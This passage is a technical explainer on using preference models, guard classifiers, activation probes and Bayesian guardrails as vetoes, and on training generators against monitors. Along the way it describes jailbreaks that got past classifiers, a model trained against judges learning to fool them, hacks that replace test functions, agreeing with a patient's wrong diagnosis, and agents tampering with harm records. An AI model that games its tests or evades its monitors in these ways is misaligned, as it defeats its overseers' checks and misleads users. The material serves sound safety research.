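Kwa and colleagues checked the tails of the score distributions of two open preference models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored random token sequences with both models and also used Starling to score 16,000 ordinary samples from a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous.

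They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would almost never produce it. Training the model to produce it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model. Stronger search methods might find worse cases.

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove that a preference model is safe to maximize. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, though they can't rule out that OpenAI's preference models had heavier tails than the open ones.

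Gui and colleagues tested whether high-scoring answers were correct, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt. They ran 13 preference models on five kinds of task, for 65 combinations. In six combinations, all involving writing code, answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than average. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at best-of-32. With Starling-7B, which appears to be the model that Kwa and colleagues tested, selection reduced accuracy from the start, and best-of-32 was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than a single draw.

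The spread of the highest scores poorly predicted which combinations would benefit from a smaller n. Labelled answers from the top of the scale predicted this very well, but so did ordinary ranking accuracy, and the data couldn't show which was better. Unlike ranking accuracy, the labelled top answers also indicate which values of n are risky. Very rare flaws matter only at large n, so a test with 32 candidates can't show that 10,000 would be safe.

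### Good rankings can be poor teachers

A preference model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, the spread of its scores also matters. To measure the effect of that spread, Razin and colleagues compressed their experiment's ground-truth scores without changing their order. The resulting preference model was 100% accurate, but its scores had a variance of only 0.11 across the generator's answers. Five ordinary preference models ranked 59% to 66% of the pairs of those answers correctly, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63.

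The perfectly accurate preference model raised true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the generator's own answers, but the comparison included only a handful of models, one of them built to have a low variance. Accuracy matters more over longer runs, where an imperfect preference model's gains level off sooner and can reverse.

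Compressing a preference model's scores wouldn't affect a veto if the developer adjusted the threshold to match. Conversely, Razin and colleagues prove that a preference model can misrank almost every pair and still train a language model quickly, if it scores one good answer far above all others. Used as a veto, such a preference model would either reject almost everything except that answer or make many mistakes about the rest.

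Some errors that help training would harm a veto. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a generator that often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives the best one. In one simulation, the best answer has a true reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Training on the true reward initially makes the mediocre answer dominant, and progress then stalls. Wrongly scoring that answer at −1 leads training directly to the best answer. A veto with the same error would block an answer nearly as good as the best.

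Shang and colleagues also show that errors among answers scoring below the generator's average usually have little effect on training, because those answers are losing probability anyway. A veto's threshold will often be in that range. They developed a version of ranking accuracy that ignores many of these errors, and it usually predicted training results better than the standard version, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 in their main experiments, which used 13 preference models and four generators.

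Benchmarks show the same split. *RewardBench 2* tests whether a preference model scores one right answer above three wrong ones. This closely resembles best-of-4 sampling, which helps explain why the benchmark's scores predict best-of-16 results much better than they predict results after reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

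One part of *RewardBench 2* comes closer to testing a veto. It uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A preference model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, with a gap larger than the differences among the right answers. The model with the highest overall score (84.1) scored 81.2 on this part, while another with a lower overall score (80.5) scored 90.6. But the test only compares answers to the same question, so it doesn't show whether one threshold would work for all questions.

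### Turning a ranking into a veto

To use a ranking model as a veto, developers need to know what its scores mean in absolute terms. They can sample answers from the generator they plan to deploy, have people label each one acceptable or bad, and fit a curve that converts a score into the probability that the answer is bad. This is called calibration. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never switches between rising and falling, but needs more labels.

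Suppose the fitted curve is

probability that the answer is bad = 1 / (1 + e^(2s − 1)),

where s is the score. If a false accept costs 19 times as much as a false reject, the cost rule given earlier blocks answers with at least a 5% chance of being bad, which means scores up to about 1.97. If the two errors cost the same, the cutoff is 50% and the threshold falls to 0.5. Changing the costs therefore changes which of the preference model's errors matter.

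Labels near the threshold are the most useful. If developers labelled 500 answers that each had about a 5% chance of being bad, about 25 would be bad, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of about one percentage point. Developers can label more answers from this range without biasing the curve, because the curve shows the chance of a bad answer at each score, not how common each score is.

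A calibration curve can be right on average but wrong for particular prompts. If a score of 2 means a 1% chance of a bad answer for recipes and a 9% chance for medical questions, a curve fitted to an even mix of the two gives 5% for both. Pairwise training makes this error likely because it doesn't fix the overall level of scores for each prompt. Fitting separate curves for different subjects helps, as does training the model on absolute labels from the start.

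Calibration can also fail when the outputs change. Gans divides a score into true acceptability and a spurious part, such as a rewarded style. If the two are related differently in deployment, optimizing the score can favour answers that have the style without being acceptable. A fixed veto doesn't push the generator towards that style, but it still needs new labels if users or generators change.

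### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, even if the preference model is poor and nobody knows how its scores are distributed. To limit the share of bad outputs that pass, a developer scores m bad outputs and sets the threshold at the k-th highest score. An output must score above the threshold to pass.

A new bad output passes only if it ranks among the top k of the m + 1 bad outputs, counting itself. If it comes from the same source as the others, every rank is equally likely, so its chance of passing is at most k/(m + 1). With m = 199 and k = 10, the limit is 5%. A poor preference model doesn't raise this limit, but it may block most good answers too.

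The 5% is an average over possible samples of bad outputs. For a particular sample of 199, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about 1.5 percentage points. To be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 5%, the developer should use the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth.

With m bad outputs, the lowest limit the method can guarantee is 1/(m + 1), so a limit of one in a million needs about a million bad outputs. Disguised answers could all be among the 5% that pass. Developers can set separate thresholds for known categories, but each category needs its own labelled examples, and people have to recognize the bad outputs to label them.

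The guarantee also does not limit the share of accepted answers that are bad. That share can be high on prompts where most of the generator's answers are bad, as in the earlier worked example.

The 5% limit is guaranteed only if new bad outputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Searching for outputs that pass, or training a generator to produce them, breaks that assumption even when the preference model and its threshold stay the same.

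## Classifiers that guard deployed systems

A guard is a classifier that checks the inputs, outputs or actions of a deployed system and can block them, so it acts as a veto. Most guards are trained on single requests or answers, each labelled as breaking a rule or not, rather than on pairwise preferences. These labels are absolute judgements, so a guard's scores mostly avoid the arbitrary constant for each prompt that makes an ordinary preference model awkward to use as a veto. The earlier results about false accepts, false rejects and the acceptance rate also apply to guards, because they depend only on which outputs pass.

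### The path of a request

In a typical chat system, an input check scores the user's request before the generator writes anything. The score is usually an estimated probability that the request breaks a rule, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold. If the request passes, the generator begins its answer, and an output check scores that too.

Some output checks wait for the complete answer, which gives the classifier the most evidence, but the user sees nothing until the check is done. Others score the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), so the system can display the text as the model writes it and stop partway through, though the user will already have seen the beginning. One high-scoring token is enough to stop an answer, so a long harmless answer is more likely to be falsely rejected than a short one. Developers therefore need to calibrate the threshold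 on whole answers.

Developers also choose what happens when a score crosses the threshold. The system can refuse, or it can draw another answer, which makes the guard a veto with redraws. It can also show the answer with a warning or hold the case for a person to review. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists human review alongside automated safeguards as a response to worrying behaviour. When the system is an agent that uses tools, the guard should score each action before it runs, because a payment can't be discarded like a draft.

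### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a guard blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, the guard blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1.9% of the blocked requests are harmful.

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99.5% of the requests the same guard blocks are harmful. In deployment, catching every harmful request would raise the share of blocked requests that are harmful only from 1.9% to 2.0%, whereas cutting false rejects tenfold would raise it to 16%.

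How much a false reject matters depends on what the system does next. If it generates another answer, the false reject only uses a little more computing power. If it refuses, about 5,000 people get no answer to a legitimate question. If it sends every blocked request to a reviewer, the reviewer reads about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one, and may well start reading less carefully.

### Redwood's injury classifier

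False rejects do little harm in story-writing, because the generator can always try another sentence. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, used this task for an early test of a very conservative guard. They gave a language model three sentences of fan fiction and had it write the next one. A classifier then had to block any continuation that introduced a physical injury to a character.

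The generator had 2.7 billion parameters and the classifier about 300 million. Contractors labelled an initial 166,210 training examples, about 10% of them injurious, and the researchers treated every "unsure" label as an injury. Over three rounds of adversarial training, the researchers then collected injurious continuations that the classifier missed and added them to the training data.

The researchers wanted the strictest threshold that left quality almost unchanged. Raters compared pairs of continuations, so a filtered generator as good as the unfiltered one would win 50% of the time. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident of a win rate above 48%. With that threshold, the system discarded any continuation that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% probability of being injurious, and drew another.

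In a test on 100,033 examples, the final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones and blocked 24.5% of the harmless ones. Filtering reduced the share of injurious continuations from about one in 41 to about one in 37,000, though the true rate after filtering could easily be a few times higher because the estimate is based on only two misses. The filtered generator's win rate was 49.4%.

The classifier trained without adversarial examples also missed two, so the test could not show that adversarial training had made ordinary failures rarer. Adversarial training did make failures harder to find on purpose, as contractors using software tools took an average of 26 minutes to find one in the final classifier, compared with 13 minutes in the original.

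The classifiers blocked about a quarter of randomly sampled continuations but 50–60% of those the system drew while filtering, presumably because stories already heading towards violence needed many attempts and so accounted for many of the draws.

Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to the strict threshold and caution that other open-ended tasks might not tolerate one. A story can continue in many ways, but a question about the dose of a drug may have only one right answer. A classifier that mistook that answer for a dangerous one would block it every time.

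The Redwood team later concluded that its first blog post had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of its goal, a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. The classifier still failed on random samples. After publication, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the team's software and produced a passage containing a violent death. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% probability of injury, below even the strict threshold.

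The team offered several explanations. It had told contractors to minimize the classifier's score while keeping an injury in the text, so they submitted mostly borderline cases and few flagrant ones. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the examples it got. With a cutoff of 50% instead of 0.2%, it would have let through more than 99% of a held-out set of the contractors' software-assisted examples. The team thought poor training choices could explain the result, so it did not conclude that robust classifiers are impossible.

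### Training a guard from written rules

Refusing a quarter of all harmless requests is impractical for a public chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes guards that Anthropic designed to stop jailbreaks with much less disruption to ordinary users. The work concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The "constitution" is a list of written rules about which content to block and which to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Listing allowed content keeps the classifier from blocking everything that sounds like chemistry.

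The developers use language models to turn these rules into training data. A model not trained to refuse writes requests that cover all the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. The developers translate and paraphrase the examples, add automatically generated jailbreak attempts, and mix in a large pool of ordinary harmless requests. When a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting for people to label thousands of examples. The guard will still tend to miss harms that the rules leave out.

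Anthropic's design had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. At each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer once that estimate crossed a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One report seemed to show a success, but the fault was in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

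The prototype refused substantially more requests than later versions. An improved version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same model without guards. It raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of attacks tested the stricter prototype, so their results and the 0.38-point increase describe different systems.

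### Cheap checks before expensive ones

A cascade screens every request with a check that uses little computing power and passes only the suspicious ones to a check that uses more. The first check escalates requests instead of refusing them, so its false alarms use extra computing power but don't block users.

In the million-request example, suppose a first check that uses little compute escalates 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. A second check that uses more compute then receives about 50,100 requests, and blocks 96% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. The system still blocks 95 harmful requests but only about 500 harmless ones, instead of 5,000, and the second check runs on only 5% of the traffic.

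These figures depend on the two checks making different mistakes. If the second check tends to misjudge the same requests as the first, it might block 10% of the harmless requests it sees, and the system would wrongly block 5,000 people again. The second check also can't catch a harmful request that the first never escalates.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the classifiers that guard its models. The company replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange" classifier, which scores an answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. This worked better but used 50% more compute. Anthropic then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, which checks the guarded model's internal activity and takes very little compute.

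Testers tried to get each system to give harmful answers to eight questions. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| Guard | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
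| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in compute, though not all of it comes from the cascades. A newer version of the more compute-intensive classifier reduces compute by a factor of three on its own.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average, but about 12% of the time they would produce one or none by chance. The testers and their incentives also varied. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists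 an automated system for finding jailbreaks as completed in October 2026. The system is meant to perform at least as well as all the company's bounty participants combined, so human testers may no longer be the hardest test of these classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier work. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. The redesign seems to have reduced compute much more than false rejections.

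The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored live traffic without affecting what users saw. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the flagged requests would have been refused by mistake. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, at most a fifth of the flagged requests could be harmful.

### Monitoring a model's activations

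A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. This takes little extra computation because the guarded model has already produced the activations. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate four-billion-parameter classifier takes about eight billion.

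Anthropic uses a probe of this kind to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. In the shadow deployment, it escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For escalated exchanges, the system averages the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. About one in 110 of these exchanges scored above the final threshold.

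Training a probe is harder than running one, because each label covers a whole exchange but the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless sentences but only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position in the text a weight proportional to e^z, where z is the probe's score in log odds. The score is averaged over the last 16 tokens so that a single odd token doesn't set off an alarm. A position where z is 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one where z is −4. The probe is therefore penalized very little for scoring the opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

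The probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed on about 7,000 saved exchanges from jailbreak attempts, nearly matching the Haiku classifier. It flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a reason to have it escalate requests rather than refuse them. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than another separate classifier's scores were. As the cascade example would suggest, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two separate classifiers.

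A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and developers can't label misbehaviour they haven't thought of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions suggested that the model had sometimes recognized a test without saying so. However, training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent description can still be misleading.

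Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving, testing and deploying monitors that inspect activations is becoming more urgent. Monitors that check only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute says researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques.

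### Guardrails based on the probability of harm

A classifier gives a single estimate, and it can be confidently wrong in a situation unlike its training data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that accounts for this uncertainty. The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a posterior probability, meaning its probability given the evidence so far, and predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. The guardrail rejects the action if any sufficiently plausible theory puts the chance of harm above a threshold.

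Suppose there are three theories and the threshold is 5%.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 30% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 3.7%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. Bengio and his co-authors instead rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones. With α = 0.05, they keep A and B and drop C. The highest remaining estimate is 30%, so the guardrail rejects the action. With α = 0.005, they also keep C, and the highest estimate rises to 90%.

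Let P be the probability the system assigned to the true theory before seeing any evidence. If α is less than δ × P, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true chance of harm for every action at every time.

In the proof, the true theory generates the evidence, so the inverse of its posterior never rises on average. That inverse starts at 1/P, and a positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior stays above δ × P, which is more than α. Because the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then stays on the list, so the highest estimate is at least as high as the true theory's.

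Unlike the conformal thresholds in the previous section, the argument doesn't require the future to resemble the past, but it does require the true theory to be among those considered. It also becomes very strict when there are many theories. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in 1,000 and a developer wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior of about 0.005% could veto an action.

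A simpler version uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm, which is B in the example. Bengio and colleagues prove that this theory's estimate is eventually at least as high as the true chance of harm if the observations are independent draws from a fixed source. A developer can't determine from the theorem how many observations that takes.

The experiment tested both versions in a toy game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and the game "exploded", killing the agent, if a reward was too high. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected nearly everything, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected little and the agent died often. Its estimates for the most dangerous actions were then usually too low. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average over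 theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The simpler version was as restrictive as this one with a very low α. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of a practical advantage over averaging, though it is a small test of an idea meant for far more complicated settings.

The game also showed that risk can build up across actions when a guardrail limits only the risk of each one. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory led to frequent deaths when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. Twenty-five actions at that limit carry a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 25 actions would require a limit of about 0.04% per action.

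Bengio and his co-authors list several obstacles to a working system. Nobody knows how to limit its overcaution, or how to compute the posteriors and find the most cautious plausible theory quickly enough to check each action. A complete theory of the world is too large to handle, so the system would have to reason with partial ones. Developers would also need to turn a written description of harm into something with a definite probability.

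As long as records of harm are accurate, no evidence can distinguish a theory about when harm occurs from one about when someone records it. Their predictions differ only if the records become inaccurate, for example because the agent tampers with them. A small α keeps both theories under consideration, so the guardrail can block the first act of tampering if tampering is harm under the true theory.

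In practice, a neural network would have to estimate all these probabilities, and the guarantee doesn't cover that network's errors. An agent that learned where the network underestimates risk could propose harmful actions that pass the guardrail.

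## Using a veto signal in training

Blocking a bad answer doesn't make the generator less likely to write another one. Developers can also train the generator on a monitor's verdicts, so that it produces fewer answers that need blocking. Most experiments of this kind target reward hacking. The bounds on a veto's errors may no longer hold after this training, because they assume a generator that doesn't adapt to the veto, and training makes it adapt.

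### Penalty, screening and constraint

With a penalty, developers lower the reward for every sample the monitor flags. With screening, they drop flagged samples from the training update. With a constraint, they set a limit on the average amount of flagged behaviour, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty until the generator meets the limit.

Suppose a generator writes four programs for the same problem. One is correct, two are wrong, and one is a hack that passes the tests without solving the problem. Valid code gets 0.5 points and passing the tests adds 3, so the correct program and the hack each get 3.5. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward. (It usually also divides by the standard deviation, which this example leaves out.) Training then makes a program more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size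 of the result.

| Treatment of the hack | Correct program | Each wrong program | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Penalty of 3 | +2.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Penalty of 6 | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| Screening | +2 | −1 | no update |

Without a monitor, training reinforces the hack as strongly as the correct program. A penalty of 3 makes the hack no better than a wrong program, and with a penalty of 6, training discourages the hack more than any other program. Under a constraint, the penalty can grow or shrink, which moves the hack between these rows.

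Screening doesn't directly lower the hack's probability. The hack can still become rarer, because making correct programs more likely leaves less probability for everything else. It can also become more common if it resembles programs that training rewards. Screening removes only the reward's contribution to the gradient. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, keep the KL penalty on screened samples, which weakly pulls the policy towards the reference distribution.

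Penalties and screening also have different effects when the monitor flags a correct program by mistake. A penalty trains the generator to avoid that program, whereas screening only discards it. If the monitor misses a hack, the hack still receives its full reward under either method.

### Why training should act as a filter

When the veto supplies the only reward, an accepted answer gets 1 and a rejected one gets 0. Under a KL penalty with weight τ, the optimal generator multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/τ), then rescales. Every accepted answer gets the same factor, e^(1/τ), so their relative odds don't change.

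For example, 20% of a generator's answers might be correct, and another 5% might be wrong but pass the veto. The veto rejects the remaining 75%.

| Generator | Correct | False accepts | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Optimum at τ = 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Optimum at τ = 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0.01% |

Correct answers are four times as common as false accepts in every row. As τ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the distribution that a veto with redraws would give. The acceptance rate here is 25%, so no answer becomes more than four times as likely as it was before training. In theory, then, a generator trained on accept-or-reject rewards has the same guarantee as the veto. Training on a graded score does not give this guarantee, because the optimum favours the answers that the score overrates most.

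The protection is weaker when developers add a monitor's penalty to another score, because training still optimizes that other score. It keeps the relative odds of two answers fixed only if they have the same total reward.

The filter property also holds for each prompt separately, but not for all prompts pooled. Suppose the veto makes no false accepts on an easy prompt, where the generator is right 80% of the time. On a hard prompt, the generator gives a right answer 1% of the time and a false accept 9% of the time. Before training, 10% of all accepted answers are wrong. If training removes every rejected answer, the generator is always right on the easy prompt and wrong 90% of the time on the hard one, so 45% of all accepted answers are wrong. The error rate among accepted answers is unchanged for each prompt, but a developer who looked only at the pooled figure might conclude that training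 had made the generator better at exploiting the veto's errors.

### Errors shared across prompts

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use the filter property as a baseline and ask why real training departs from it. Their main answer is that the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes an answer more likely on one prompt tends to make it more likely on others.

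Consider a wrong answer that is equally likely on every prompt and that the verifier accepts on a share u of prompts. Let V be the verifier's acceptance rate. Where the verifier accepts the wrong answer, it earns 1, which is 1 − V above average, and training pushes it up. Where the verifier rejects it, it earns 0, which is V below average, and training pushes it down. If the shared parameters spread each push evenly across all prompts, the net push is

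u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V.

With an acceptance rate of 50%, an error that the verifier accepts on 75% of prompts gets a net push of +0.25, and one that it accepts on 10% gets −0.40. As training raises the acceptance rate, the threshold for a positive push also rises, so an error can grow at first and shrink later. The full calculation gives more weight to prompts where the generator often makes the error and to prompts whose updates strongly affect one another. It covers only one of several influences of similar size, so it indicates a direction but doesn't predict the final result.

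The experiment used 64 prompts, each asking for the product of two numbers from 2 to 9. The generator was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that answered with two digits. With only 100 possible answers, the researchers could calculate every probability exactly instead of estimating it from samples. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer on every prompt, so it made the same number of errors in every condition. The conditions ranged from a different wrong answer for each prompt to the same wrong answer for all 64.

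The hack fraction is the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts. It was 0.128 before training. When each prompt had its own wrong answer, it fell to 0.025 after training, and true accuracy was 97.4%. When all prompts shared the same wrong answer, it ended at 0.160, and true accuracy was 84.0%.

The fall to 0.025 is clear, but the rise to 0.160 is uncertain, because its standard error is 0.050 and the ten runs ended anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11. Other training settings give much stronger evidence of amplification. At three times the learning rate, the shared error grew in all ten runs, by 0.60 on average. With GRPO it grew by 0.66, and with plain gradient descent every accepted answer ended up wrong. But at the two highest learning rates, even the unshared errors grew. Whether hacking rises or falls therefore depends on the step size, but it ended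 higher with shared errors than with unshared ones at every learning rate where training converged.

A control experiment supports the explanation. Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, so that an update on one prompt couldn't affect another. The difference between shared and unshared errors almost disappeared. When all prompts had the same error, the copies' hack fraction fell by 0.09 and their accuracy was 95.9%. Hacking fell even without a shared transformer because gradient training favours the more probable of two equally rewarded answers, usually the correct one.

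A strong KL penalty brought training back to the filter baseline, which was not always an improvement. With unshared errors, the penalty reversed the reduction in hacking and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The most useful experiment for developers with limited time to fix a verifier compared two repairs. One removed an error that the verifier accepted on every prompt, and the other removed the same number of scattered errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The verifier's reward stayed above 0.97 throughout, so developers could not have detected the problem by monitoring it.

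This is a very small model with errors that the researchers planted. They suggest that the same effect might explain why studies of language models disagree about whether training amplifies reward hacking, but they haven't tested this.

### The 2025 comparison of penalties and screening

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compares penalties with screening on a language model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve programming problems in an environment with a loophole that let a program replace the function that was meant to test it. Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole 0.09% of the time. After training without any intervention, it exploited the loophole 79% of the time.

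They then trained with several monitors, using each one both for screening and for a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer. They ran every combination with three random seeds. Two of the monitors were artificial, made by flipping some of the true labels at random.

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | about 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| True labels with 10% or 30% flipped | less hacking, but more damage to coding | more hacking, but less damage to coding |
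| Probe on the model's activations | no hacked runs | 1 of 3 runs hacked |
| Language-model judge | hacking mostly suppressed | 2 of 3 runs hacked |

Penalties suppressed hacking better than screening did, with hacking rising above 20% in only one penalty run but four screening runs. Screening interfered slightly less with the intended learning. At equal monitor accuracy, it left coding performance about 2.3 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). Both findings fit the worked example, in which screening neither discourages a hack nor penalizes a correct program that the monitor flags by mistake. With only three seeds, though, one unlucky run can reverse a comparison between two monitors.

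Even with true labels, screening let a little hacking develop. Some programs solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. These didn't meet the study's definition of a hack, so screening kept them and training rewarded them. Replacing the function became more common, and some actual hacking appeared alongside it.

Poor monitors caused a different problem. The judge caught 85–95% of hacks, but its overall accuracy during training was only about 50%, so it also flagged a lot of legitimate work. When screening discards most of a batch, the few hacks it misses can dominate the update.

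A penalty can also be too small. Let c be the share of hacks that the monitor catches, f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake, and r the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. With a penalty w, a hack earns 3.5 − c × w on average and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3r − f × w. Honest attempts therefore pay better only if

w > 3 × (1 − r) / (c − f).

With c = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a penalty of 3 is enough for problems the model solves more than 20% of the time. For problems it can't solve at all, the penalty has to exceed 3.75. In one run with a 90% accurate monitor, hacks still earned an average of 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for a wrong answer, and hacking spread. *Steering RL Training* suggests a penalty of 4 for that case, but warns that a larger penalty does more harm when it is applied to honest work.

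### Random errors and systematic errors

In the 2025 benchmark, a penalty based on the probe, which was 80% accurate during training, stopped hacking completely. A penalty based on a 90% accurate monitor with random errors left 15% hacking on average. The larger study that Wong and colleagues published in November 2026 mostly found the reverse. They ran every experiment with ten seeds and added two environments to the programming one. In one, the model answered patients' questions and could earn partial credit by agreeing with a wrong diagnosis the patient suggested. In the other, it wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing details.

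In the programming environment, most runs still hacked when the researchers penalized outputs flagged by an ordinary probe or judge. Monitors with random errors, at 70% or 90% accuracy, suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and, as in the earlier rewards, a hack earns 0.5 points if caught and 3.5 if missed. If the misses are random, every kind of hack earns 0.8 points on average, and the generator gains nothing by switching kinds. If the monitor instead always misses one kind, which makes up 10% of hacks, that kind earns 3.5 points every time, so training makes it more common until the monitor catches almost nothing. The two monitors would have had the same accuracy in a test before training, and as fixed vetoes they would have let through the same number of hacks.

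Training against realistic monitors taught the model to produce outputs that the monitors misjudged. In three of the runs that used a judge, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, dropped by 30–34% on the same outputs. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had performed similarly beforehand.

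The difference from the 2025 result probably comes from the probe's training data. The earlier probe had learned from hacks in the same environment, whereas the main probes in the 2026 study had learned from unrelated examples of deception. When the researchers trained a probe on hacks from the programming environment, it again suppressed hacking well. But a developer needs examples of a hack to build such a probe, so this approach is little help against hacks nobody has found yet.

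### How strong the signal should be

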